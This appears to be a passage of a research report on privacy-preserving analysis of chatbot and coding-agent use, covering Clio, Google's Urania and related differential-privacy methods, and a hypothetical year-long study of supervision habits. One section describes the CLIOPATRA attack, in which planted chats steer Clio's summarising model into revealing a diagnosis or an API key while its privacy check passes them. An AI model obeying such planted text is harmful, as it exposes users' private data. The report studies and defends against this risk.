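Shao and colleagues at Stanford tested their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations by measuring how evenly the answers were spread across the categories, on a scale where 0 means that every conversation got the same label and 1 means that all labels were equally common. Most facets scored about 0.75 to 0.80. The team found that Claude kept choosing the middle of a five-point scale on some questions, and changed those to six points. This measure cannot detect wrong answers, and a model that assigned labels at random would score close to 1.

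Even with access to transcripts, some doubt about behavioural labels would remain. When two people in the Copilot study judged whether users had completed their tasks, they agreed on only 62% of the conversations they both read. Judging whether a user supervised carelessly is probably harder.

Some labels can be checked against automatic session records, without reading the transcripts. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with these records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. If a program also extracted the approval setting and any delete commands from the log, only the judgement of how much was at stake would depend on how a question was worded.

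Speed is another constraint. The pilot took about six months from the first partnerships to Anthropic's announcement in August, and Anthropic said it was slow by the standards of an AI company and took a lot of staff time. Over roughly the same months, auto mode went from a trial in March to the default setting in August. A research group that proposed a study of the trial on the day it began would probably have received its results after auto mode became the default.

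## Google's Urania: usage reports with differential privacy

Google researchers built Urania for a purpose similar to Clio's, but around a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one conversation. Clio's privacy protections, from its prompts to its minimum group sizes, come with no mathematical proof. Urania enforces its limit by adding random noise, so its usefulness for an offset study depends on how large the noise is relative to the changes in users' behaviour.

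### The dispute over Clio's protections

*CLIOPATRA* reports an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio. They mixed 100 invented medical chats into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew each invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the diagnosis by planting chats similar enough to the patient's that Clio would put them all in one cluster. The planted chats brought the cluster up to the minimum size, and their wording led the summarising model to name the diagnosis in the published description.

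The attack extracted the diagnosis from up to 65% of the chats, and nearly all of those diagnoses were correct. A language model that guessed from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. The 65% figure comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Alibaba's Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, the figure was 17%. It fell to 2% when the sample grew to 100,000 chats, even though the attacker then knew five symptoms.

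Across four families of models, Clio's automatic privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a diagnosis, and it gave more than half of them the best possible score. The attack also recovered the API key (a password for software) from 56 of 100 coding chats. Those chats told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which made the key more likely to appear in the summary.

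Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too much work for what it would yield. It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would then have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster and pass both automated and human review. Anthropic also points to an audit by Imperial College London, whose team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits and re-identified no one. The auditors came closest when they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

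The *CLIOPATRA* researchers reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. They note that the auditors worked only from published data, whereas an outside researcher in Anthropic's pilot, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance and plant chats to match. They also cite Anthropic's reporting on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

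A rough calculation supports Anthropic's view that the risk to any particular person is small. Suppose Clio samples 250,000 sessions from 100 million, or one in 400, and publishes only clusters of at least 50. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to expect 49 of them in the sample, and the target's own chat would be missing 399 times out of 400. But an attacker with many targets would occasionally succeed, and nobody could predict whom the attack would expose. *CLIOPATRA* argues that a privacy claim has to cover every person in the data, including unusual ones, and Clio cannot promise that.

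Cluster descriptions can also leak private information without an attacker. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial chats and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. When the cluster summaries quoted example chats, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 chats and deleted text that matched known patterns. No strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%. The lack of leaks was partly to be expected, because the deletion rules covered the patterns of the planted strings. Clio's prompts ask for general descriptions instead of quotations, so the 50 out of 52 figure does not estimate how often Clio leaks.

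### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a release can depend on any one protected unit, which may be a conversation, a user's day or everything a user ever did. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the release, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra unit. *M* satisfies differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible releases,

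Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The inequality must hold in both directions. Epsilon (ε) bounds the privacy loss, and delta (δ) allows for a small chance, often around one in a million, that the bound fails. When ε is small, *e*^ε is close to 1, so every release is almost equally likely with or without the extra unit.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain session is in the data. If δ is zero, reading the release can raise that belief to at most *e*^ε ÷ (1 + *e*^ε). That is 51% at an epsilon of 0.04, 73% at an epsilon of 1 and 99.3% at an epsilon of 5. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. It also holds if the attacker has planted chats, because those chats are in the data with or without the target's session.

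The simplest way to meet the condition for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. The width of the distribution is set by

*b* = sensitivity ÷ ε

Here the sensitivity is the most that one protected unit can change the count. If the unit is a session, adding one session changes the count by at most 1, and the probability of any noisy result changes by a factor of at most *e*^(1/*b*), which equals *e*^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*, or about 1.4 ÷ ε when the sensitivity is 1.

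At an epsilon of 1, this noise would typically throw off the difference between two counts by about 2, which would hide the drop from 57 to 56 risky users that exposed one person in the earlier example.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, by Google's Alexander Knop and Daogao Liu (2025), describes two further properties that make a larger system possible. First, nothing done to a private release afterwards can weaken its guarantee. Second, the epsilons of separate releases add up, so a developer has a limited budget to divide among the statistics in a report, and repeated reports about the same people use up more of it.

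### How Urania writes a report

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is the same as Clio's up to the point where software converts each conversation's summary into an embedding.

Urania groups the embeddings with a noisy version of k-means. Ordinary k-means returns the cluster centres and each conversation's cluster, but Urania's version returns only the centres because the cluster assignments would reveal individual conversations. Urania then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre internally, adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

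For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts. Removing one conversation could change five counts, so the noise on each has to be five times as large as for a single count. If this step has an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7, and a keyword that appears in only ten conversations is hard to tell from one that appears in none.

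Finally, a model writes the cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations or their summaries. An instruction hidden in a planted chat can therefore do little more than change the few keywords the chat contributes, and a patient's diagnosis could appear only if it was on the keyword list.

The privacy protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics from a version without privacy protection it still found. It found 72% at the loosest setting and 8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, partly because the noisy k-means placed some centres where there were no conversations. The first step up in privacy removed 11% of the summaries but lowered topic coverage by 36%, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappeared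 from the results entirely. Careless delegation might be among them if it were an uncommon topic.

The loss of detail is more worrying because even the strictest setting gives a weak guarantee. The epsilons for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list add up to 5 in the strictest setting and 17 in the loosest. At 5, the bound would allow an attacker to go from even odds to near certainty.

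In practice the protection may be better than the bound, which describes the worst case. *CLIOPATRA* tested the same attack on a version of Urania that used the possible diagnoses as its keyword list. With Claude models, every diagnosis the attack extracted from Clio was correct, compared with 65% from Urania at an epsilon of 50 and 48% at an epsilon of 25. Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the three *CLIOPATRA* researchers, also worked on Urania. Google's own test is less informative because its attack barely worked on either system. It measured how well an attacker could tell whether a sensitive chat was in the data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Google's imitation of Clio.

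### The Gemini image study

Google has since used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images during the first quarter of 2026, as reported in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). Urania sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters, and a model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the user asked to remove an object. The privacy guarantee covered individual conversations, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero.

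Image editing has little to do with risky delegation, but the study shows what a developer gains and gives up at such a strict setting. With Urania, Google could compare types of use and report, for example, that users making social media images started again with a new prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say the noise made precise comparisons impossible for some measures, such as the number of words and adjectives in each type of conversation. They generally treat the results as showing directions and rough rankings.

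Some of the uncertainty comes from sampling rather than privacy protection. The study ranks countries by how often users specified where objects should go, from Malaysia at 32.2% to the United States, in tenth place, at 28.1%. A country could qualify with just over 100 such conversations, so Estonia, at 29.1%, may have supplied as few as 350 conversations in total. Its figure would then have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, enough to move it almost anywhere in the top ten.

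The study also could not show whether people asked for different things as they gained experience, because the data contained no information about users. Tucker-Ray and colleagues list this as an open question, and an offset study has to answer the same question about delegation. Google's privacy rules also kept people from reading the conversations, so the researchers could not check the model's labels against them.

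An epsilon of 0.04 is very low for so many statistics. If Google had divided it evenly among the 21 questions, without using any of it for clustering, the noise on each count would have had a standard deviation of about 740 conversations, and the average cluster contained only about 2,600. The likely explanation is that the conversations in the study were a random sample, and sampling lowers epsilon.

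A conversation that is not in the sample cannot affect the release, and an attacker does not know which conversations are in it. If each conversation enters the sample independently with probability *q*, a method known as Poisson subsampling, and the analysis of the sample has an epsilon of ε, then the epsilon for the whole population is

ε(population) = ln(1 + *q* × (*e*^ε − 1))

Suppose Google sampled one conversation in 100. An analysis with an epsilon of 1.6 would then have an effective epsilon of slightly less than 0.04, and the noise on each of the 21 counts would fall from about 740 to 19. Google describes the sample only as a small fraction of total use, so the real rate may differ. The benefit depends on keeping the list of sampled conversations secret.

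Clio also samples sessions at random, but sampling without noise gives a much weaker guarantee. If Clio draws one session in 400, each session has a 1-in-400 chance of being in the sample with no mathematical protection. In differential privacy, this corresponds to a δ of 0.0025, thousands of times the value usually allowed.

### Noise in a sample of 250,000 sessions

Privacy noise would hardly matter for common behaviour. If 4% of 250,000 sampled sessions involve risky delegation, the count is 10,000, with a standard error of about 98 from sampling alone. At an epsilon of 1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is still about 98.

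The table gives the combined error for three counts from a sample of this size. The 100 harmful incidents are the number expected in the earlier undo example before the feature existed, and the last row is for an event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

| Expected count | Sampling error alone | With noise, ε = 1 | With noise, ε = 0.1 | With noise, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 risky sessions | 98 | 98 | 99 | 172 |
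| 100 harmful incidents | 10 | 10 | 17 | 142 |
| 2.5 rare events | 1.6 | 2.1 | 14 | 141 |

The rare event becomes undetectable once epsilon falls to 0.1, because the noise is then more than five times the expected count. Even at an epsilon of 1, an analyst could not reliably distinguish 2.5 events from none.

Differential privacy would let the developer publish a count that Clio would withhold. If half of the undo feature's benefit were lost, incidents would fall from 100 to about 75, which is below Clio's minimum of 100. A noisy count needs no minimum if the developer chose the category before looking at the data, because the noise already hides any single session. The developer could publish both counts, each off by a session or two.

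The estimate of offset would still be poor because the counts are small. It is 50%, with a standard error of 23 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from sampling. A sample ten times as large would cut the standard error to 7 points, while the privacy noise would stay the same size. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise would raise the standard error in the original sample from 23 points to 42.

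A joint table of supervision by risk has four cells, and each session falls into only one of them, so the noise on each cell is the same as for a single count. Noise of 1.4 would not obscure the difference between the 60 and 480 unsupervised risky sessions in the earlier example.

Differential privacy protects the model's labels whether or not they are correct, and labelling errors are a far bigger problem than the noise. If the model's specificity falls by one percentage point between two samples of 250,000 sessions, about 2,400 more safe sessions receive the risky label, which is 1,700 times the noise at an epsilon of 1.

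### Categories that stay the same

All these calculations assume fixed categories, but Urania's clusters, like Clio's, can differ from one dataset to the next. As in Clio, each record also belongs to only one cluster, even if it fits several topics. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes both problems and proposes a system, DP-SPIN, that avoids them.

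DP-SPIN starts from a list of concepts that the analyst draws up without using the protected data. For each record, software divides one point among up to three concepts. The system adds up the points, adds noise and releases the ten highest-scoring concepts with their noisy totals. A language model then writes a summary from those totals, and a separate program rejects any summary that mentions other concepts or gets a comparison wrong. For a study of agents, the list might include "changes a live database" and "sends a message outside the company". Their totals would measure the same thing in June and July if the list and the software that assigns the points stayed the same.

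Releasing only the top ten concepts would usually leave out rare kinds of harm. Razeghi planted records about an extra concept and found that it rarely appeared in the release until there were enough of them. An analyst who already knows which concepts matter could instead publish all the noisy totals. Razeghi tested the system on financial complaints and reviews of beauty products and restaurants, so its accuracy on long agent sessions is unknown.

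A fixed list cannot reveal a kind of risk that nobody has thought of. To discover new topics, *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces Urania's clustering with language models. One model call summarises each conversation and extracts keywords. The system then adds noise to the keyword counts and discards rare keywords. Another call proposes topics from the remaining keywords, and a third assigns each conversation to a topic. The process repeats within each topic to find narrower ones.

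Calliope's results degrade less than Urania's at a small epsilon. As the noise increases, fewer of Calliope's keywords survive and its topics become broader, while Urania's clusters become close to random. With no keywords at all, Calliope's model would propose topics from general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues found that Calliope's cluster names made it easier for a model to match conversations to the right cluster, and Calliope also did better in side-by-side comparisons, although Urania had twice the stated epsilon. Calliope costs more to run, about $175 compared with $40 for one dataset of roughly a million short requests.

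Even so, discovering topics privately requires something like an aggregation minimum. An unusual keyword could reveal that someone's conversation was in the data, so the system must hide words that only a few conversations contain. If each conversation supplies up to five keywords, with an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, a keyword must occur in roughly 80 conversations to pass the threshold, which is no better than Clio's minimums for finding rare harm.

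The third offset question needs a record of which features occur together, and another Google system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to providing one. A model first turns an analyst's questions into a set of attributes. SHIP then labels every conversation on each attribute, measures noisy counts for combinations of labels, and generates an artificial table whose rows match those counts. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without further loss of privacy. In a test on WildChat, a model answered factual questions using only each system's output. Its accuracy with SHIP's output was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than with the best alternative's.

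SHIP might not preserve the three-way table that an offset study needs most, because it measures combinations of only a few attributes at a time and estimates the rest. If SHIP measured only pairs, readers of its artificial table could not be sure when the unsupervised risky sessions took place, just as they could not with separate two-way tables. Running SHIP separately on each period would avoid this problem, as would publishing the three-way table directly with noise.

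### Protecting users instead of conversations

An epsilon means little without the privacy unit, because the same release can protect one conversation well and a person's whole history badly. Tucker-Ray and colleagues guarantee an epsilon of 0.04 for each conversation. Epsilons add up across a person's conversations, so the guarantee for someone who had 200 of them weakens to 200 × 0.04 = 8. An attacker who starts with even odds can reach at most 51% confidence at an epsilon of 0.04, but up to 99.97% at 8. The real leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one. For someone with 750 sessions, like the most active Claude Code users, the bound would be 30.

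Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, and the paper leaves protection of whole users to future work, although Knop and Liu's article for general readers says that epsilon measures the influence of "any single user's contributions". Calliope's guarantee is also for single documents. This matters for a study of delegation because habits show up across a person's sessions, and a guarantee for one conversation does not protect that pattern.

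*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes two ways to protect each user's data as a whole. The developer can prove a guarantee for single records and multiply it by the number of records per person, as in the example of 200 conversations. Or the developer can cap each person's contribution, either by discarding the excess beforehand or by using an algorithm that enforces the cap.

When Clio samples one session in 400, most people contribute one session or none, so a low cap on sessions per person would discard little. A study of individual change, however, needs many sessions from each person. Suppose the 250,000 sessions are the complete records of 12,500 people, with a cap of 50 sessions each. Removing one person can now change a count by up to 50, so the noise has to be 50 times as large, with a standard deviation of 71 at an epsilon of 1 and 707 at an epsilon of 0.1. A rise from 10,000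 to 15,000 risky sessions would remain visible at either setting, but noise of 71 would make a count of 100 incidents nearly useless.

A lower cap reduces the noise but discards sessions from the heaviest users, who may also delegate the most. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. In the invented example below, 10,000 light users run ten sessions each, and 1% of their sessions are risky. Another 2,500 heavy users run 60 sessions each, and 6% of theirs are risky. After a safeguard is added, the heavy users' risky share rises to 9.3%, while the light users' share stays at 1%.

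| Cap on sessions per user | Risky share before | Risky share after | Apparent growth | Noise in each count, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (nothing discarded) | 4.0% | 6.0% | 50% | 85 |
| 50 | 3.8% | 5.6% | 49% | 71 |
| 20 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 42% | 28 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 33% | 14 |

For a safeguard that halves harm, a cap of ten would therefore produce an offset estimate of 33% instead of 50%. If light users had changed more than heavy ones, the estimate would be too high.

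The cap can be chosen without revealing anyone's data. *Click Without Compromise* counts each person's contributions every day and sets the cap at a noisy percentile of those counts. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method that comes within a factor of two of the best possible cap when the set of categories is fixed. Both methods set the cap from the data, which could mislead a before-and-after study. If usage grew and the cap rose from 20 to 50 between the two periods, the measured risky share in the example would go from 2.7% to 3.8% even if nobody had changed their habits, and an analyst would see 42% growth in risky delegation. The cap therefore has to be the same in both periods.

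For rare harm, counting people loses less accuracy than capping sessions. The number of users who had at least one harmful incident changes by at most one when a person leaves the data, however many sessions that person ran. The noise at an epsilon of 1 is therefore 1.4 again, and 100 incidents spread among nearly 100 people would be measurable with full protection for each of them. Each person would count only once, so the figure would understate harm if the same people kept having accidents.

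Counting people works less well for risky delegation, because the total could rise just because usage rose, as it could for long Codex tasks. DP-SPIN has an option that avoids this by adding up each user's points across all their records and scaling them down to a fixed maximum. If the maximum is one point, a person with 60 sessions counts no more than a person with one. In Razeghi's tests on reviews, adding noise to every concept's total still identified the most important concepts almost as well as a version without noise. With this limit on each user's points, the results describe the average person's mix of work instead of the average session's, which suits the question of whether people changed. But most of the harm may come from a few heavy users, and their sessions would hardly affect the result.

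## A one-year study of the same users under differential privacy

No published study of agent use has followed the same people before and after a safeguard was introduced. If a developer ran such a study, each result it published would reveal a little more about the same group of people. A hypothetical study can show how much privacy they would lose.

In a hypothetical study with invented user numbers, a developer follows 100,000 users of its coding agent for 52 weeks and gives all of them an undo feature at the start of week 27. The developer wants to know whether the same people supervise the agent less afterwards. A user counts as "hands-off" in a period if more than half of their sessions ran on auto-approve, and as "hands-on" otherwise. Default settings stay the same all year, so a change in someone's auto-approve rate reflects their own choice. The privacy guarantee has to cover everything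 a person did during the year.

### What 52 weekly releases cost

Every week, the developer could publish the number of hands-off users, with Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1. The noise would have a standard deviation of about 14, which is tiny compared with a count of 30,000. But someone who is hands-off all year adds one to all 52 counts, and an attacker could combine the counts to learn more about that person.

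Composition means calculating the total privacy loss from several releases about the same people. In its simplest form, the epsilons add up, so 52 releases at 0.1 give a total of 5.2. An attacker who started out 50% sure that a person was in the data could then become at most 99.5% sure.

Simple addition assumes the worst outcome every week. In practice, random noise makes some counts point towards a person's presence and others away from it, so the losses partly cancel. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, developed a way to take this into account, called zero-concentrated differential privacy. It gives each release a number, ρ (rho), that limits both the average privacy loss and how widely the loss varies. The total for the year takes three steps:

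1. A release with an epsilon of ε has a ρ of at most ε² ÷ 2, which is 0.005 here.
2. The ρ values add up, and 52 × 0.005 = 0.26.
3. The total converts back to an epsilon by the formula ε(total) = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

With a δ of one in a million, the result is 0.26 + 2 × √(0.26 × 13.8), or about 4.1. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes this kind of conversion as fairly tight but not optimal, so the best possible figure is somewhat lower.

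The saving depends on the number of releases. Below about 31 releases at this epsilon, simple addition gives the smaller total.

| Releases in a year, each at ε = 0.1 | Total by simple addition | Total by zero-concentrated accounting, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 52 (weekly) | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 365 (daily) | 36.5 | 11.9 |

A total of 4.1 would still allow an attacker to go from even odds to 98% confidence, but the noise makes that outcome extremely unlikely. Bun and Steinke show that the privacy loss behaves roughly like a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. With a ρ of 0.26, the average loss would move an attacker from 50% to about 56%, and the loss would take them beyond 85% only about one time in 50.

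The developer could also replace the Laplace noise with normally distributed (Gaussian) noise, which suits this accounting better. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation of 14 has half the ρ, which lowers the total for the year to 2.8.

Whatever the accounting method, weekly counts would not show whether the same people changed. If the number of hands-off users rose from 30,000 to 38,000, anywhere from 8,000 to 38,000 people could have become hands-off, because the counts don't track individuals from week to week.

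### Running totals and the tree method

Counting each person every week adds to the privacy loss. The developer could instead count each user once, in the first week they are hands-off, and publish a running total. A jump after week 27 would suggest that the undo feature had changed some people's habits.

Theorists call this continual observation, meaning that a system keeps publishing updated results as data arrive. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) distinguished two guarantees for it. Event-level privacy hides a single event, such as one visit to a website, while user-level privacy hides a person's whole history. The paper gave the example of a website where people checked whether they had swine flu. Most people would use it once, so hiding one visit would be enough to protect them. Event-level privacy is also enough for the running total,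 because each user is counted at most once in the year.

Henzinger and Safavi, in *Securing Dynamic Data*, compare two simple ways to add the noise. The first adds fresh noise to every running total. Someone first counted in week 1 affects all 52 totals, so the noise on each has to be 52 times as large as for a single count. The second adds a little noise to each week's new cases and then sums the noisy numbers. Each person affects only one week's number, but the errors accumulate over the year.

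The tree method, which Dwork and colleagues and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) proposed independently, lies between the two. It groups the weeks into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and adds noise once to the number of new cases in each block. The total for week 47 is the sum of five blocks: weeks 1–32, 33–40, 41–44, 45–46 and 47. Each person falls into at most six blocks, one of each size, so each block needs only six times as much noise as a single count. No total needs more than five blocks, so few errors accumulate.

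The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the least accurate running total when the whole series has an epsilon of 1.

| Method | 52 weekly totals | 365 daily totals | 8,760 hourly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on each total | 74 | 516 | 12,388 |
| Noise on each period's new cases | 10 | 27 | 132 |
| Tree method | 19 | 36 | 71 |

For the 52-week study, adding noise to each week's new cases is simpler and more accurate than the tree method. The tree method's error grows slowly with the number of updates, so it allows very frequent updates and becomes the better choice at around a thousand. Going from weekly to hourly totals makes its error less than four times as large, while the error from adding noise to each period's new cases becomes 13 times as large.

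A better algorithm is unlikely to change this much. In *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved that no private method's error can grow more slowly with the number of updates than the binary tree mechanism's, although constant factors can still improve. Their proof also covers a developer that waits until the end of the year and publishes all the running totals at once. To avoid the error that comes from publishing many totals, the developer would have to publish fewer of them.

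These errors apply only when each person contributes one event. If the developer counted every switch between hands-on and hands-off, someone who changed every week could contribute about 50 events, and the noise would have to be about 50 times as large to hide them. According to *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021), the field's main difficulty is that one record affects outputs at many points in time.

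### Daily budgets and remembered answers

Apple handled people who contribute data for years by giving each device a privacy budget that renewed every day. Devices add noise before they send anything, so even Apple does not receive the true data. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) reports the limits found by examining the software. Each item sent had an epsilon of 1 or 2. A device could use up to 10 a day on links into apps, 4 on new words, 1 on emojis and 1 on searches, for a daily total of 16, and the researchers found no lifetime limit. At that rate, the total over 52 weeks would be 5,824, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. They called on Apple to publish its settings, give users a choice and limit the total privacy loss per device.

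Apple's actual protection is probably much better than this sum, because Apple removes identifiers from the reports, which makes it harder to combine one person's data from different days. Ted is writing things, a blog with a list of real uses of differential privacy, says that Apple's documented guarantees cover single data-collection events. It restates them per person per day, and the feature that learns where Safari users mute videos still has an epsilon of 16. The blog adds that Apple's removal of identifiers and mixing of reports would presumably justify a stronger guarantee.

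A daily guarantee makes more sense when a person's days are mostly unrelated. Supervision habits persist, and the undo study has to link a person's records to measure them. If the developer advertised its weekly counts as having "an epsilon of 0.1", it would mislead readers about the year, because that figure applies only to each week.

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple has since extended its use of differential privacy to learn about the emails people write. Apple creates sample messages and sends numerical representations of them to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device picks the sample closest to its owner's recent emails, and Apple learns which samples are picked most often but not which one any device picked. Repeating this process could show that a topic had become more common, but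 not whether the same people had changed what they wrote about.

Google took a different approach in its Chrome browser, described in *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014). It builds on a 1960s survey technique for sensitive questions. Each person flips a coin in secret. On tails they tell the truth, and on heads they flip again and let the second coin choose "yes" or "no". They give the true answer 75% of the time, so anyone can deny a particular answer, but the surveyor can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes". A single answer has an epsilon of about 1.1.

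Repeating the survey with fresh coin flips removes deniability, because the true answer of someone who says "yes" 75 times out of 100 is almost certainly "yes". With RAPPOR, the browser therefore flips the coins once for each true value, remembers the noisy answer and reuses it until the value changes. It also randomises each report a second time, so that nobody can track a browser by its remembered answer.

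Erlingsson and colleagues warn that remembering answers fully protects users only if the true value doesn't change, or if its changes are uncorrelated. Their extreme example is a daily question about age in days. The undo study would have the same problem because it looks for change. A user who stays hands-on keeps one remembered answer all year, so if the answer changes, the user must have switched. With the coin-flip probabilities above, the remembered answer would change for 62.5% of the people who switched, and anyone who could link enough of their reports would know for certain that they had. The other 37.5% would get the same remembered answer before and after, so their reports wouldn't reveal the switch.

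Adding noise on the device also makes the estimate less accurate. With 100,000 users, the coin flips would put the estimated number of hands-off users off by about 270, compared with just over 1 for noise added centrally at the same epsilon. Adding noise on the device is worthwhile when users do not want the company to have their data. The developer of a cloud-based agent usually has the session logs already, so it can add the noise centrally.

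### One table for the whole year

Another design uses much less of the privacy budget by linking each user's records inside the protected system and publishing only the result. A program counts each user's sessions and auto-approved sessions in weeks 1 to 26 and in weeks 27 to 52. At the end of the year it classifies each user as hands-off or hands-on in each half, counts the users in each of the four combinations, adds noise to the counts and releases them. The table shows invented true counts, with one possible noisy release in brackets.

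| | Hands-off after the launch | Hands-on after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off before | 28,000 (27,994) | 2,000 (2,016) |
| Hands-on before | 10,000 (9,987) | 60,000 (60,009) |

Each user falls in exactly one cell, however many sessions they ran, so adding or removing a person changes one count by one. An epsilon of 0.1 therefore covers the person's whole year, and the noise on each cell has a standard deviation of about 14. The 10,000 people who became hands-off and the 2,000 who made the opposite change are both clearly visible. The weekly counts, with the same noise, would have a total epsilon of 5.2 and would show neither group.

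The table does not show whether the undo feature caused the switches. The developer could find out by withholding the feature from a random half of the users until the study ended. The table would then have eight cells, but each user would still be in only one, so the privacy loss would not change. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 users with the feature became hands-off, and 3,000 of the 50,000 without it. The difference of 2,000 would have a standard error of about 88, almost all of it from chance differences between the two halves.

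But with a single table, the developer has to fix the question before looking at the data, including what counts as hands-off. If the developer decided after seeing the results that 80% of sessions would have been a better threshold than half, a second table at the same epsilon would bring the total to 0.2, and ten follow-up tables would bring it to 1.1. To avoid this, the developer could publish a more detailed table at the start, sorting users into ten bands by their auto-approve rate in each half of the year, which makes 100 cells. Anyone could then add up cells to apply a different threshold without increasing the total epsilon. With the original threshold of half, each of the four totals would combine 25 cells, and the noise would grow from 14 to about 71.

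The developer could also add a category for people who stopped using the agent. Without it, the table would describe only those who stayed, and people who had a bad accident may be among the first to leave.

Each user's records also have to stay linkable all year. Once a program has read the approval settings, the study needs only a few tallies per person, not the conversations, though a developer's deletion rules may not allow keeping even those tallies. Differential privacy protects the published table but not the tallies, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

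Dwork and colleagues considered this danger too, and designed counters that add noise to their memory as well as their output. The developer could likewise store each user's first-half state with the coin-flip method, so that an intruder could not be sure about anyone's earlier habits. The estimate of 10,000 switchers would then be off by about 170 instead of 14, which is still accurate enough to be useful.

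### Private estimates of the average change

A table that puts people into categories would not show changes within a category. Someone whose auto-approve rate rose from 55% to 95% would count as hands-off both times. The developer could instead calculate each user's change in auto-approve rate and publish the average with noise. A person's rate can move up or down by at most 100 percentage points, so one user can move an average over 100,000 people by at most 0.001 points. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 0.014 points. But increases and decreases would offset each other in the average, while the table can show both.

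*Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression* (Sopa, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) extends this idea to regressions with several variables. The method fits a separate regression to each person's records and averages the coefficients. To decide how much noise to add, it searches for a small region that contains nearly everyone's coefficients. It starts with a very large region and halves the radius until a noisy check shows that too many people fall outside. It then excludes the outliers and adds noise in proportion to the region's size. The privacy guarantee covers a person's entire record, and the method provides private confidence intervals.

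In the simulations with 15 time points per person, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 89.5% of the time with 300 people and 95.0% of the time with 4,800. Differential privacy made the intervals 15% wider in the smaller group and 2% wider in the larger one. Adding people improved accuracy more than following the same people for longer, because a person's records resemble each other.

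Comparing two groups, as the undo study would need to do, was harder. The researchers analysed lung measurements from 695 children with asthma, about three fifths of whom received an additional medicine. The rate at which the children's lung capacity grew came out almost the same with and without privacy. But the standard error of the difference in growth between the two groups more than doubled under privacy, and over half of the 1,000 private estimates of that difference had the opposite sign to the ordinary one. Neither analysis gave good evidence of a real difference. The undo study would have more than 100 times as many people, but it would also need a stronger privacy guarantee than the one in this test, which corresponds to an epsilon of up to about 8 by Bun and Steinke's formula.

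The method also assumes that each person's records contain enough data to fit a separate regression. That is reasonable for auto-approve rates, but the method would work badly for changes in risky delegation, since many users may hand an agent a live database only once or twice a year.

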